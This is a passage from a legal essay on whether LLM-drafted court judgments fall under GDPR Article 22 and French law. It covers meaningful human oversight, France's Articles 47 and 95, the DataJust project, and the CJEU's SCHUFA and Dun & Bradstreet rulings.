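In *Data protection and judicial automation*, Almada and Dymitruk (2022) connect the subject to the right to a fair trial. They consider uses ranging from saving time to helping decide cases, and identify bias and opacity as problems that data protection safeguards could reduce. A biased summary can harm a tenant even if a judge signs the ruling, so it makes sense to look beyond solely automated decisions. Article 22 itself, however, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Brkan thought in 2017 that automated support was compatible with the GDPR as long as a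 human judge took the final decision, but the guidelines that followed required more.

### When human involvement counts

According to the Article 29 Working Party, a decision is not solely automated if a system in effect makes a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding. But a controller cannot avoid the ban by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the ban still applies.

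Human involvement counts only if the oversight is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it occurs, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

Regulators have since added detail. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), covering both Article 22 and Article 11 of the Directive. The final guidance followed on 23 July 2025 and applies to controllers in all sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS),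 which supervises the EU's own institutions, analysed how oversight fails in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and then listed practical controls in *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

None of these documents is addressed to judges, and their legal weight is limited. The EDPS offered no legal interpretation in the first of its two papers and did not design the second as a formal compliance test. A footnote in the Dutch draft cites France as a country that prohibits algorithmic decisions in the legal domain, but this overstates Article 47, which concerns evaluations of personality. One can still work out what the criteria would mean for the judge in the deposit case if an LLM had proposed the outcome.

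| Criterion | Source | What it would ask of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Article 29 Working Party | Be free to reject the draft, in practice as well as on paper |
| Competence | Article 29 Working Party, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Be able to decide the case unaided, and understand broadly how the model works |
| All relevant data | Article 29 Working Party | Read the lease, inventories and letters as well as the model's summary |
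| Timing | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Step in before the model has settled the outcome, or analyse its draft thoroughly |
| Workload | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, EDPS | Take enough time, with a cap on the number of drafts to review |
| Second reviewer | EDPS | Have a colleague check the ruling independently |
| Unaided practice | EDPS | Decide some cases without the model from time to time |
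| Records | EDPS | Log each departure from the model's proposal |

Judges meet the requirement of having authority to overrule a system more easily than almost anyone else, because no court manager may tell them how to decide a case. The usual worry is about employees such as the advisers in Polish job centres. They could formally overrule an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but the EDPS recounts that some of their managers discouraged or forbade it. A court can still put pressure on judges through statistics, for example by expecting them to finish thirty deposit cases a week because they receive ready-made drafts.

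Any judge should be competent to decide a deposit case alone, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also expected reviewers to understand, at least in general terms, how an algorithm reaches its results. The Basque Country shows what can happen without that understanding. Since 2010 it has used a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence between partners, first to help the police and later judges as well. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and in some cases followed the tool's advice uncritically. Even an expert can explain only in general terms why an LLM produced a particular sentence. A judge can realistically know the typical errors, such as invented precedents and omitted evidence, and has to check the rest against the file.

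The requirement to consider all relevant data is harder to meet. Regulators had in mind a reviewer who has information the machine lacks. In one of the Dutch examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a colleague sees that the worker was at the dentist. With an LLM, the reviewer can be the one who lacks information. If the LLM has processed the whole file and the judge has read only the model's two-page summary, the draft draws on material the judge has not seen. If the summary omits something, even a judge with full authority and an excellent knowledge of tenancy law cannot notice the omission. Reading the summary and the draft is therefore not enough to meet at least this requirement.

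The timing of human review matters because of anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the information one sees first. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned that intervention is less meaningful if a person only checks a finished output, since the decision has essentially been made by then, although a thorough analysis at that stage can still count. It suggested having reviewers decide several cases before they see the algorithm's answer, then comparing the results to find out whether they have enough room for their own judgment. A judge could do this alone by writing down who should win, and why, before opening the model's draft.

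The reasons in a draft judgment may not make its mistakes easier to spot. In an experiment from 2021 that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in written case descriptions. They chose less accurately when software recommended the wrong treatment and added a limited but easily understood explanation. The experiment did not involve judges or LLMs, but a draft judgment is also a recommendation with an explanation, and LLMs write very readable explanations.

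In the same paper, the EDPS goes further than the 2018 guidelines on one point. It considers a process equivalent in effect to an automated one if a person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, it wants organisations to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to design their oversight accordingly. Applying this approach to Article 22 would bring many signed judgments closer to the ban, though the EDPS did not claim that the law already goes that far. The approach is also difficult to apply because it depends on why a judge agreed with a draft, and the signed text is the same whether the judge studied the file and reached the same conclusion or simply trusted the model.

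This is presumably why the 2026 checklist emphasizes measurement so heavily. The EDPS suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system, auditing samples of decisions and planting artificial errors to see whether people notice. Low override rates prove little by themselves, because a careful judge will seldom have reason to disagree with a good model. Planted errors are more informative. A court could test judges with invented case files, but it could hardly insert false evidence into drafts for real litigants, and the EDPS limits such tests to situations where they do not affect individuals.

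Outside the courts, regulators can demand this kind of proof. A September 2025 memo by the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, records the data protection authority's concern that people did not always intervene meaningfully after an algorithm had selected a taxpayer, or that the administration could not yet show that they did. Article 55(3) prevents the authority from asking a judge the same question. A court could voluntarily keep the records and let a judicial body examine them, but a log of every draft a judge rejected would also reveal much about how that judge deliberates. Many judges would see that as a threat to the independence that Article 55(3) protects.

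## France rewrites its ban, 2018 to 2022

In early 2018, France had until May to adapt its 1978 act to the GDPR and to the parallel directive on criminal matters. The government's bill went further than the European texts required by letting public bodies make many more individual decisions solely by algorithm. The Assemblée nationale's report on the bill, *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif à la protection des données personnelles* (Forteza, 2018), quotes the CNIL's warning that this change reversed a "general and major" principle of human intervention. Court decisions were a side issue in the bill, but the two chambers disagreed about them too.

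### The Sénat's wider ban

The existing sentence on courts applied only when a ruling involved assessing behaviour and the processing was intended to evaluate personality. Joissains (2018), in *Amendement n° COM-60*, proposed a shorter sentence that would bar any court decision from resting on profiling as the GDPR defines it. The Sénat's law committee, for which Joissains was rapporteur, adopted it in March.

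The Sénat's proposal would have been a much wider ban. It applied to every kind of ruling, and profiling in the GDPR includes evaluating a person's health, economic situation or movements. Suppose a family judge sets child maintenance using a program's estimate of what a father could earn if he worked full time. The Sénat's text would have banned this because the program evaluates the father's economic situation. The older wording would not have banned it, because earning capacity is not an aspect of personality.

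None of the five points in the amendment's explanatory note mentions courts. The most likely motive was to bring the French wording closer to the GDPR, which is the reason the note gives for rewriting the rest of the article.

A joint committee failed to settle the differences between the chambers, and in April the Assemblée nationale returned to the older wording. In an amendment to the provision on criminal matters, Forteza argued that a ban on rulings based on profiling was less protective than a ban on all rulings based on automated processing of personal data. That is true, but the sentence Forteza restored still covers only evaluations of personality, and only in rulings on behaviour. The Assemblée nationale therefore replaced the wider text with the narrower one while arguing for more protection. A litigant could cite Forteza's explanation today to support a broad reading, although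 it is hard to reconcile with the words parliament adopted.

The law is dated 20 June 2018. An ordinance of 12 December 2018 then renumbered the whole act, making the general provision Article 47 and the one for criminal matters Article 95.

### The wording of Articles 47 and 95

Both articles appear in *La Loi Informatique et Libertés et la législation française*, an annotated edition of the act by AFCDP, a French association of data protection officers. They open with the same paragraph on courts:

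| French text | Translation |
|---|---|
| *Aucune décision de justice* | No court decision |
| *impliquant une appréciation sur le comportement d'une personne* | involving an assessment of a person's behaviour |
| *ne peut avoir pour fondement* | may have as its basis |
| *un traitement automatisé de données à caractère personnel* | automated processing of personal data |
| *destiné à évaluer certains aspects de la personnalité de cette personne* | intended to evaluate certain aspects of that person's personality |

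The second paragraphs are similar but not identical:

| Article 47 | Article 95 |
|---|---|
| *Aucune décision* (No decision) | *Aucune autre décision* (No other decision) |
| *produisant des effets juridiques à l'égard d'une personne* (producing legal effects for a person) | the same |
| *ou l'affectant de manière significative* (or significantly affecting them) | the same |
| *ne peut être prise sur le seul fondement* (may be taken on the sole basis) | the same |
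| *d'un traitement automatisé de données à caractère personnel* (of automated processing of personal data) | *d'un traitement automatisé de données* (of automated processing of data) |
| *y compris le profilage* (including profiling) | *destiné à prévoir ou à évaluer certains aspects personnels relatifs à la personne concernée* (intended to predict or evaluate certain personal aspects of the person concerned) |

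Article 47 then lists exceptions to its second paragraph. Article 95 has no exceptions, but it adds a third paragraph that bans any profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data.

### "An assessment of a person's behaviour"

A ruling involves an assessment of behaviour if the judge must evaluate how someone has acted or is likely to act. Sentencing, pre-trial detention, child custody disputes and dismissals for misconduct all qualify. A bank's claim for unpaid loan instalments normally doesn't, because the judge compares the contract with the payments and it makes no difference whether the borrower was reckless or unlucky. The first paragraph therefore does not apply to such a claim, however much of the work a computer does.

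The paragraph can apply to the same debt in a different procedure. French law reserves relief from over-indebtedness for people who have acted in good faith, so if the borrower applies for it and the lender objects, a judge may have to assess the borrower's conduct. The deposit case from the opening section is less clear. Deciding who scratched the floor means establishing what someone did, but *appréciation* suggests an evaluation, and a judge could call this only a finding of fact.

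The last words of the paragraph limit the ban to processing that evaluates the personality of "that person", the one whose behaviour the court is assessing. If a judge convicts a defendant of assault partly because software rated the main witness as a truthful person, the ruling assesses the defendant's behaviour, but the software evaluated the witness. On a strict reading, the paragraph does not apply unless telling the truth in court counts as behaviour that the judge also assessed.

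### "Basis"

The word *fondement* ("basis") still appears without *seul* ("sole"). If a judge refuses to release a suspect for four reasons, and one is a computer-generated score for impulsiveness, the decision has a forbidden basis even though the other three reasons might have been enough.

However, the breach may have no consequences. The Cour de cassation does not overturn a ruling because of a flawed reason if the result did not depend on it. If the other three reasons clearly support detention, the court could treat the score as superfluous and uphold the decision.

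### "Intended to evaluate aspects of personality"

A personality test that sorts defendants into impulsive and cautious types clearly falls under these words. It is harder to classify a program that uses only a suspect's address, job and past absences to estimate the chance that the suspect will miss the next hearing. A prosecutor could argue that the program forecasts an event and has nothing to do with personality. The second paragraph of Article 95 supports that argument because it covers processing intended to "predict or evaluate" certain "personal aspects". Lawmakers used only "evaluate" and "personality" in the first paragraph, so they presumably meant it to be narrower.

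The defence would answer that a forecast of whether someone will turn up is an evaluation of that person's reliability, whatever the program's makers call it. The prosecutor's reading is closer to the text, but the defence's fits the purpose of the rule better, because judges would use the forecast in the same way as a personality score.

The word *destiné* ("intended") has tied the rule to the purpose of the processing since 2004. By contrast, Articles 44 and 46 of the same act also cover effects. They let people reuse published court decisions only if the processing has neither the purpose nor the effect of re-identifying the people involved. Similar wording in Article 47 would have covered a tool, such as an LLM, that evaluates personality even if no one designed it to.

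French courts have had few opportunities to settle such questions. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025), an empirical study of access to information about algorithms, notes that people in France hear little about court challenges to automated decisions, even though the rules are fairly dense.

### Whether the second paragraph binds courts

Until 2018, the second sentence of the general provision began "no other decision", as Article 95's does now, and "other" can be read in two ways. If it means decisions other than court decisions, only the first sentence bound courts, and no French rule stopped a program from deciding a debt claim on its own. If it means decisions other than the rulings described in the first sentence, the second sentence also covered a judgment on a debt, which therefore could not be based solely on automated processing. The 1978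 text supports the first reading, because its second sentence expressly covered only administrative and private decisions.

Article 47 removes the problem by omitting the word "other". "No decision" includes court decisions on any ordinary reading. The omission came from Joissains's amendment. Its explanatory note describes two other changes to the sentence, the addition of decisions that significantly affect a person and the extension to all automated processing, but does not mention this one. The Assemblée nationale rejected the amendment's first sentence, but the enacted law reproduces the second sentence word for word. Parliament may therefore have extended the rule to courts without intending to.

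A civil court in France therefore has to observe both paragraphs. It may not base a ruling on behaviour even partly on an automated evaluation of personality, and it may not let automated processing alone decide anything that has legal effects for a person. The debt claim that falls outside the first paragraph comes under the second if no judge takes part. AFCDP's marginal note on Article 47 summarises the whole article as a ban on decisions on the "sole basis" of automated processing, which omits the stricter rule in the first paragraph.

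The article does not define "sole basis". In September 2014 a study by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, proposed confirming that human intervention must be real and not merely formal. A member of parliament asked the government what it planned to do about the proposal, and the government pointed to transparency rules, according to the exchange published by the Assemblée nationale. The present text contains no such confirmation, so the term has to be interpreted using the European guidance on meaningful human involvement.

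Article 95 is still ambiguous because it kept the word "other". It also seems narrower than the directive it implements. Article 11 of the directive covers any solely automated decision with an adverse legal effect, but the second paragraph of Article 95 also requires the processing to predict or evaluate personal aspects. If a program convicted drivers from speed camera photographs alone, the directive would apply, but it is hard to see which personal aspect the program would have evaluated. A French court would have to interpret Article 95 in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, which favours counting court decisions among the "other" decisions.

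### The exceptions France left open

France kept two of Article 22's three exceptions, those for contracts and explicit consent, in the second paragraph of Article 47. Forteza's *Amendement n° CL235* (2018) attaches the GDPR's minimum safeguards to both. The controller must also disclose the rules of the processing on request, except for legally protected secrets.

France used the third exception, authorisation by law, only for individual administrative decisions, which do not include judgments. A fully automated judgment would therefore need either explicit consent or a new law. The first paragraph has no exceptions, so a defendant cannot agree to a ruling based on a personality score, even if the score is favourable.

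The chambers also disagreed about how far administrative automation should go. Joissains wanted to limit it to cases in which a program strictly applied legal rules to facts that someone had established and classified by other means. This would have left every question of judgment to a person. One reason for the proposal was the system for allocating university places, *Admission post-bac*, which had ranked candidates by unpublished criteria with a weak legal basis. The final law did not adopt the limit and relied instead on duties to inform people and explain decisions.

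### Decision 2018-765 DC on self-learning algorithms

A group of senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. They argued that if an administration decided by algorithm alone, it would give up its power to assess individual situations. They also argued that an algorithm that learns may revise the rules it applies, so officials would no longer know which rules had produced a decision.

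The Conseil constitutionnel, in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, upheld the provision. It reasoned that the law only let the administration assess a person's situation with rules and criteria that the controller had defined in advance. The administration gained no power to apply anything but existing law. The court then relied on three conditions:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If officials cannot disclose how it works without breaching a protected secret, they may not use it as the sole basis.
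- The person must be able to ask the administration to reconsider, and the answer may not rest exclusively on the algorithm. A judge can also review the decision and demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The processing may not involve sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin.

The controller must also have enough command of the processing to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it worked in their case. Parliament had added this duty through Forteza's *Amendement n° CL237* (2018). The court concluded from this duty that an algorithm that can revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the controller cannot be the sole basis of an administrative decision.

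The Assemblée nationale's report had interpreted the same duty as an outright ban on self-learning or "black box" algorithms. The court's version is milder because it allows an algorithm that has learned its rules from data if the controller checks and approves each change. It may still be impossible to explain such an algorithm's result in detail, which is probably the greater problem for complex models.

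The decision does not settle what the Constitution requires of courts, because the senators had not challenged the first paragraph and the judges expressly declined to rule on unchallenged provisions. Their reasoning suggests that automated judgments would be harder to uphold. One safeguard they relied on was a judge's power to review what the algorithm had done. If the algorithm were itself the judge, that safeguard would disappear unless the law gave every litigant an appeal to a human.

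The court also upheld the provision that bars the CNIL from supervising courts' data processing when they act in their judicial role. The senators had objected that the law gave other constitutional bodies no such exemption.

### Dispute platforms and the profiling of judges

Part of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019 regulates private companies that offer conciliation, mediation or arbitration online. It added Article 4-3 to the law of 18 November 2016. Under that article, such a service may not have algorithmic or automated processing of personal data as its sole basis (*seul fondement*). A service that uses such processing must inform the parties and obtain their express consent. It must also be able to explain the processing in detail to any party who asks, a duty copied almost word for word from the 2018 law.

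This rule is stricter than the second paragraph of Article 47 in that consent does not lift it. If a landlord and a tenant both want a program to arbitrate their €900 dispute, the platform still has to involve a person. The rule is weaker than the one for courts in that an arbitrator may consider an automated personality profile as long as something else also supports the award.

Article 33 of the same law protects judges from automated evaluation. France was preparing to put its court decisions online, and companies could have used them to work out how individual judges tended to rule. The article prohibits anyone from reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the object or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices. Offenders risk up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld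 the prohibition in March 2019, accepting that profiling judges could expose them to pressure or lead parties to choose a court strategically.

The ban on profiling judges includes an "object or effect" test, which the ban on profiling litigants does not. A program that reveals how often a named judge grants bail breaks the 2019 rule even if its makers did not intend it to reveal this.

Research on groups of decisions remains possible. *Justice et intelligence artificielle, préparer demain* (Pécaut-Rivolier and Robin, 2020), by a judge at the Cour de cassation and a mathematician, describes using AI to compare how courts in different regions handle consumer credit cases and to look for bias. Regional comparisons don't require judges' names. It is harder to check from published rulings whether a particular judge always follows a machine's suggestion, because that means analysing the judge's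 professional practice.

Publication was slow. According to *Éthique de la réutilisation des décisions de justice* (2022), a decree of June 2020 defined which decisions to publish and what to remove from them, and an order of April 2021 set dates for each level of court. The Cour de cassation and the Conseil d'État published first.

### DataJust, a reference tool for injury awards

French courts put a figure on each kind of harm an injured person suffers, including pain and disfigurement, and different courts award different sums for similar injuries. The government sought to make these awards more consistent through *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (Journal officiel, 2020), which allowed the justice minister to process personal data for two years to develop an algorithm called DataJust. The algorithm was meant to help evaluate public policy on liability, produce an indicative scale of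 compensation, help victims and insurers settle, and inform judges deciding injury claims.

The data consisted of every appeal ruling on personal injury issued by civil and administrative courts from 2017 to 2019. The two highest courts removed the parties' names before passing the rulings on, but the files still contained dates of birth, medical histories, earnings and criminal convictions. The files also contained the names of other people mentioned in the rulings, who would normally include the judges, but the decree prohibited using names alone to select a category of people. People whose data was included had no right to object to the processing.

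The decree appeared during the first Covid lockdown, and lawyers protested. The ministry attributed the timing to the Conseil d'État's schedule in a reply to parliament that October, *Publication du décret n° 2020-356 portant création du traitement DataJust* (Sénat, 2020). It presented the project as a test of whether an indicative scale was possible for harm such as suffering or disfigurement. Members of the Assemblée nationale had already proposed a resolution that May to regulate "predictive justice", meaning tools that forecast case outcomes from large collections of rulings, according to Gaye Palettes (2020).

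DataJust would probably have fallen outside both paragraphs of Article 47, because it measured injuries and sums of money rather than personality, and a judge would still have decided each claim. The Sénat's version of the first paragraph might have covered it, because estimating how an injury has affected a particular victim's health or earnings comes close to profiling.

The concern was that the scale would influence judges. The ministry called it indicative but also wanted more uniform awards, which a scale can only achieve if judges move towards it. Pécaut-Rivolier and Robin point to a principle that French law has maintained since the Revolution. Under Article 5 of the Civil Code, judges may not decide by laying down general rules, and each ruling has to answer the particular case. Compensation scales already existed in 2020, so DataJust did not create this tension, but an official scale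 drawn from thousands of rulings would have carried more weight.

Pécaut-Rivolier and Robin use the example of compensation for dismissal to compare two kinds of decision aid. In the first, the judge chooses the criteria that matter, such as length of service, and receives the range of awards in similar cases, which gives the judge something to check. In the second, a learning algorithm finds a formula that reproduces past awards as closely as possible, without reconstructing the reasoning behind them. The judge receives a single sum and doesn't know how the formula weighs the facts.

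DataJust's developers were working on tools closer to the first version. A June 2022 presentation by the ministry's civil law department, *DataJust* (Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, 2022), shows a search engine, a compensation scale and charts of descriptive statistics. Six lawyers labelled rulings by hand so that one data scientist could train software to find each type of harm and the sums the parties had claimed, offered and received.

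The rulings were hard to read automatically. Some omitted the victim's date of birth or the severity ratings for certain injuries. In others, the award did not reflect the harm. Suppose a court values a cyclist's suffering at €20,000 but awards €10,000 because the cyclist ran a red light. A program that reads only the award would treat such suffering as worth €10,000. The team entered the full value by hand, so a person still had to read the ruling.

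Opponents challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État. One of them, the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2021), contested the procedure behind the decree, its purpose and its need for so much personal data. The court heard the case on 17 December 2021 and dismissed the challenges on 30 December. Two weeks later, the press reported that the ministry was abandoning the project.

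The Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau gave technical reasons in its review. Each ruling contained too many relevant details, there were too few rulings to learn from, and the team could not guarantee fully reliable results with the techniques then available. Substantial human supervision was still needed. The Conseil d'État had ruled only on a decree that authorised development, and DataJust was never used in court, so no court had to decide whether a judge who awarded the scale's middle figure in every case would have complied with the second paragraph of Article 47.

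## The EU Court of Justice widens the word "decision", 2023 to 2025

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. Lawyers usually call the case *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency in the dispute, which began with a refused loan. The judgment changed where lawyers look for the decision in a process with several steps, so it also matters to a judge who starts from a model's draft.

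### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA sells banks and other businesses forecasts of whether people will pay what they owe. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to estimate the probability that the person will pay, called the score.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse refused to intervene, so OQ went to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

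The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023, taking the three elements of Article 22 in turn. It found the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. The effect on OQ was harder to establish because a score has no effect until somebody uses it, so the judges looked at how lenders used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers a loan in almost all cases when their score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22, and the agency needs one of the article's exceptions.

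The judges applied "solely" to SCHUFA's calculation alone. They did not ask whether anyone at the bank read the application, and they treated the bank's conduct only as evidence of how much the score mattered. On this reasoning, the score still falls under Article 22 if low scores nearly always lead to refusal, even when a loan officer studies every application carefully.

It is unclear how "strongly" the lender must draw on the score, and the judgment also speaks of a "determining role", which sounds more demanding. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a London barristers' chambers, Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the court on the case, had proposed that the lender must also draw strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". Neither the question from Wiesbaden nor the CJEU's answer contained those words. It is therefore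 unclear whether a single case of heavy reliance is enough, although the finding about "almost all cases" describes a practice.

### The gap between the agency and the bank

SCHUFA argued that only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. On that view, SCHUFA owed OQ no explanation of an automated decision, because it had not made one. The bank might have owed her an explanation but could not have given it, because it had received only the score and not the calculation behind it. The GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions and its limits on using sensitive data in them would not have applied to the score either. The CJEU concluded that where three parties are involved, treating the score as mere preparation would create a risk of circumventing Article 22.

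The ruling closed this gap, but it made the legal status of a score depend on what somebody else does with it. The same score is a decision if a bank follows it, but probably not if the bank treats it as one factor among ten. A week after the judgment, a comment on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) called it "less clear" that a score can be a decision at all, and noted how much the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders' behaviour.

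In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examined processes that combine automated and manual stages, and found it unclear which stage counts as the decision under Article 22. They warned that an early automated stage can rule out results that a person might have chosen later, and that lawyers who look only at the last stage will miss this. Suppose a court's software sorts deposit claims into "hearing needed" and "probably unfounded", and the judge spends two minutes on each claim in the second pile. The judge decides every claim, but the sorting has already hurt the chances of those in the second pile. Binns and Veale doubted that courts would reach clear and consistent answers for realistic systems. In *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), Francesca Palmiotto argued that the legal definitions fit practice poorly because most systems assist officials instead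 of replacing them, and proposed a finer classification of what the systems do.

A court can also treat the last step as the decision and demand more of the person who takes it. The CJEU did this in 2006, long before the GDPR. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by one of the court's judges, puts the case at the start of its case law on the subject. Spain had refused a visa and entry to two Algerians married to Spaniards, solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared European database. The alerts gave no reasons. The CJEU held that Spain should first have checked whether the two men posed a genuine threat. Advocate General Kokott had compared automatic reliance on an alert to handing the decision over to the authority that issued it.

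The CJEU took a similar approach in 2022 to airline passenger data, which EU states screen automatically for signs of terrorism and serious crime. In 2018 and 2019, five out of six people the screening flagged were false matches. According to Biltgen, the judges required that a person review each match individually under clear rules, that the authorities document the review, and that its result take precedence over the machine's. This approach is attractive for a court with an LLM because it regulates what the judge does, which the court can control, and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a draft is a "decision".

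### The explanation a person is owed

OQ had wanted to know how SCHUFA arrived at her score. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The agency told her it had used certain socio-demographic data "weighted equally", according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law. Biltgen adds that the information she received pointed to a particularly good credit rating, despite the refusal. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, but when the customer tried to enforce that ruling, the authority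 responsible for enforcement decided that the agency had already told her enough. A Vienna court then asked the CJEU what would count as a sufficient explanation.

The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if they are complicated, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. The judges suggested it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could tell a customer that her assessment would have been positive if she had lived at the same address for three years instead of one.

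If the agency considers part of the information a trade secret, it must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A national law may not give trade secrets priority in every case, as an Austrian provision did.

The main purpose of the explanation is to let the person state a point of view and contest the decision. The reasons in a judgment justify the result in law, for example that the landlord owes €900 because the landlord has not proved who damaged the floor. A judgment can give excellent reasons of this kind and still lack the account of the processing that *Dun & Bradstreet* requires, which covers the documents the model received, the instruction the judge typed and the details that affected the draft.

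An LLM can't reliably give this account itself, but a court could apply the CJEU's suggestion about different data by running the same instruction with and without the inventory that mentions scratches near the window. It would need to run each version several times, because an LLM may answer the same question differently each time. If the tenant wins in nineteen of twenty runs with the inventory and in six of twenty without it, the parties learn that the inventory mattered, even though nobody can follow the calculation. No ruling yet shows whether a court would accept such a test as "meaningful information".

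Article 15(1)(h) guarantees this information only for decisions that fall under Article 22. A litigant can therefore demand it only if the draft, or the judgment that follows it, counts as a solely automated decision.

### Proving that a score mattered

As of December 2026, the CJEU does not appear to have revisited the meaning of "decision". National courts have had to apply its two rulings, sometimes reluctantly. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes an Austrian judgment of May 2025 that gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complains that most German civil courts have instead kept their old position and found new arguments for it.

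On 21 October 2026, three weeks after Janal's article, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in four cases in which people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA won the appeals, and the cases went back to the higher regional court in Dresden. But Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the written reasons require SCHUFA to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other, if the score really decided whether a business would deal with the person. A general reference to trade secrets does not release SCHUFA from that duty.

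Customers usually can't see how a bank makes its decisions, so the judges also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. If SCHUFA sends a score and the bank refuses a contract shortly afterwards, courts presume that the score caused the refusal. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes this presumption but criticises the other half of the ruling, under which people get the deeper explanation of how the system rates them only after a score has put them at a disadvantage, such as a refused contract.

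A similar presumption would help litigants who suspect that a judge has signed a ruling written by a model. If a log shows that a model finished a draft at 10.02 and the judge signed the same text at 10.06, a litigant can reasonably ask the court what the judge did in those four minutes. But OQ knew that a score existed, whereas a landlord who loses a deposit case won't know that the court used a model unless the court discloses it.

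### Uber, Ola and nominal review

On 4 April 2023, eight months before *SCHUFA*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Both companies controlled the whole process themselves.

Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that Article 22 did not apply because a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases first. The district court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it because Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the company dismissed them. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic of the automated decision.

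In the Ola case, the company calculated earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" for its drivers and used them as inputs to automated decisions, including the allocation of rides. The Court of Appeal ordered Ola to explain how it used the profiles and scores. The court didn't need *SCHUFA*'s reasoning about an outside agency, because Ola both calculated the scores and acted on them.

These rulings clarify what the EU's data protection authorities meant when they warned against token human involvement. They also place the burden of proof on the company, since only it can show what its reviewers did. The issue persists. Uber was fined €825 million in 2026 for closing drivers' accounts automatically without human review, according to *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine* (Duman, 2026).

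### A model's draft under the *SCHUFA* test

Suppose the judge in the deposit case uploads the file, types "write the judgment" and receives a complete draft ordering the landlord to pay €900. The judge reads it and signs. Neither the CJEU nor, it seems, any national court has ruled on whether the draft would then count as the "decision" under Article 22.

A draft judgment that names the winner and the sum should easily count as a "decision", since a probability of repayment can be one. The draft has no legal force until the judge signs it, but SCHUFA's score never had legal force either.

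Whether the draft is solely automated depends on what the judge typed. If the judge types only "write the judgment", no person helps choose the winner. The software company's employees designed the model and a clerk scanned the lease, but people also designed SCHUFA's formula and entered its data, and the Court still treated its credit score as an automated decision. If the judge states the outcome in the instruction, the draft is not a solely automated decision, even if the model writes every sentence. Many instructions will fall between these two, such as "I lean towards the tenant, but check", which arguably leaves the decision open.

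The remaining element is the effect on the parties, where the judge's habits matter. Two judges might each sign what the draft proposes in 190 of 200 deposit cases. One reads the file and writes down who should win before opening the draft, while the other reads only the draft. The Wiesbaden court measured reliance by how often the result follows the output, and by that measure both judges draw strongly on the model. But the first judge would have reached the same results without it. Agreement between a good judge and a good model is no sign that the judge depends on the model. A court applying *SCHUFA* to drafts would therefore have to ask whether the draft caused the outcome, and the first judge's notes would be good evidence that it did not.

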